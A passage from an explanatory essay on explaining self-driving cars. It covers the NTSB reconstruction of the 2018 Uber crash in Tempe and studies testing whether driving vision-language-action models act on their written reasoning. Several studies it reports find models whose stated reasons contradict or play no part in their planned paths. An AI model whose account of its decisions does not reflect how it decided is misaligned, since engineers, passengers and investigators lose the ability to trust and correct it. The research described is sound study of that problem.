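An intervention is more informative. If someone switches the dashboard light on by hand, a human driver will not brake, but the confused network will. De Haan and colleagues used interventions to correct this confusion by finding which inputs the network should ignore. They trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then either let it act with different subsets or asked an expert what to do in situations where different subsets led to different actions. *GABRIL* (2025) instead steers training away from misleading cues using recordings of where human experts look.

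### Nine entries before a collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving system, which combined lidar (distance measurement by laser), radar and eleven cameras. Software labelled each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted its path. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system had recorded:

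| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the SUV's lane |
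| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the assumed goal was to continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the earlier positions, which left it with only one position and no speed. Two positions recorded a second apart, the second 1.4 metres closer to the SUV's lane, would have shown someone crossing at walking speed.

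The labels in this record came from radar and lidar, not from a camera network, but an image classifier doing the same job would have raised the same problem. If an engineer had asked for an explanation of the label "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds, a faithful heat map might have marked the wheels and frame. The engineer would have had little reason to object, since the woman was pushing a bicycle. But the map would have contained no information about the change from "other" a moment earlier or the positions that the system had just discarded.

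A single correct label would not have been enough for the system to predict that the pedestrian would cross. The system assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, and it had to track them as pedestrians long enough to observe their speed before it could predict that they would cross. The useful question was therefore how the path prediction would have changed if the system had kept the positions recorded under earlier labels. Uber later changed the software to keep these positions when a label changes.

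An early correct prediction would have left the SUV room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was about 74 metres away and travelling at 20 m/s. The system could increase its braking by 5 m/s² each second, up to a limit of 7 m/s², so it would have needed about 42 metres to stop.

Classification was only part of what went wrong. The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to delay braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. It was also not designed to brake hard when that would only make a collision less severe. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking, and the operator was looking down at a television show streaming on her phone. The NTSB criticised Uber's safety culture and its supervision of operators. It made six recommendations but did not ask for explanations of the classifier in any of them.

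The investigators could follow these events because Uber had divided the task into steps with readable results. NVIDIA avoided such divisions in PilotNet. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), which describes a later version that outputs a path, warns that hand-designed interfaces between stages can lose crucial information. The Tempe crash supports that warning, since the lost positions were such information. But if Uber had used a single network from pixels to path, the investigators would have had no list of labels and predicted paths in which to find the loss.

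### Cars that state their reasons

Many recent driving models generate text describing their reasoning before they output a path. These vision-language-action models usually build on large pretrained transformers instead of ordinary CNNs. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that some designs produce the text and the path from the same visual features without making the path depend on the text. Such a model might generate text saying that it is slowing down for a pedestrian, and then output a path that slows the car, even though the text did not influence the path.

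Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested this dependence by training models with and without particular inputs. Besides images, a model normally received text that gave the car's speed, its recent positions and its route. The scores come from simulated driving in which other traffic does not react to the car, and higher is better:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Images, text about motion and route, written reasoning | 92.4 |
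| The same without written reasoning | 92.6 |
| The same without images or written reasoning | 92.5 |
| Images and written reasoning, without the text about motion and route | 79.2 |
| First model, with a contradictory decision inserted into its reasoning | 92.2 |

A model that received no images did as well as one that received images and generated explanations. Like the networks in de Haan and colleagues' study, these models could apparently do well by continuing the car's recent motion. This makes the comparison a weaker test of reasoning, because learning from the scene can do little to improve a model's score.

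Song and colleagues avoided that problem in another experiment by mirroring the sideways part of the car's past path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, while leaving the images unchanged. In every output they inspected from one model, the written reasoning still supported the original turn, but the planned path went the other way.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models understand which objects matter. At a green light, for example, the light is a reason to go, a pedestrian waiting by the crosswalk could soon become a reason to stop, and a parked car at the roadside is irrelevant. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of questions about such distinctions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Across the models, accuracy was almost unrelated to how closely their paths matched those of human drivers (a correlation of −0.1). Because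 this correlation compares different models, it doesn't show whether any one model acts on its stated reasons.

To test whether driving models act on their stated reasoning, Chembu and colleagues replaced the reasoning of several models with contradictory versions. The path of Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA, did not change, but they tried this on only one scene. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports a conflicting result from a test called VLADriveBench, in which intervening on models' reasoning in a driving simulator affected the actions of Alpamayo 1.5 but not those of another model, ORION. One unchanged path is weak evidence against a result from a wider test. The reasoning may also influence only some decisions, such as whether to slow down.

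Training can somewhat strengthen the connection between a model's stated reasoning and its driving decisions. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Gammelli and Pavone (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that faithfully reflects how the model decided. Training on written reasons could improve a model's driving even if the reasons it gives play no part in its decisions. Their training method improved faithfulness by 4% over existing training meant to align reasoning with action, and by 18% over training that only reduced errors in the path.

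*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) tests the stated reason against the scene as well. It removes the object cited in the model's reasoning and has the model generate new reasoning and a new path. If the stated reason for braking is a pedestrian, removing the pedestrian should normally change both. If the car still brakes, the pedestrian was not needed for the decision, though a red light might also justify stopping. New reasoning that still mentions a pedestrian does not describe the scene.

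### Passengers, engineers and investigators

Kim and Canny list passengers, insurers, police and developers among the people who need to understand a self-driving car, but they did not test their heat maps on any of these groups. A passenger mainly needs to know whether the car has detected a hazard and what it will do next. A short sentence or a highlighted pedestrian can provide this, but only if it appears in time and matches the car's action. In Tempe, the operator's warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. *Drive the Thoughts* studies software that compares a model's stated reasoning with its planned path while the car is driving. This could catch a mismatch, such as a stated left turn and a planned right turn. A match would not establish that the reasoning caused the plan, since both may come from the same source.

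*A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) remarks that a heat map may not satisfy someone who is developing a steering system. An engineer who has to find out why the car drifted needs to know what to change, and learning only that the network relied on the road is of little use. Engineers can get more specific answers by blacking out or moving regions of the image, or by mirroring the car's past path, and they can repeat these tests on thousands of recorded scenes.

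Investigators have to explain a single event after it has happened. In Tempe, they had the exact software version, a playback of the sensor data, and a timed record of labels, predicted paths and actions. For a car controlled by a single network, the closest equivalent would be to save the sensor data and the network's weights, so that investigators could rerun the network with the pedestrian moved or the past positions changed.
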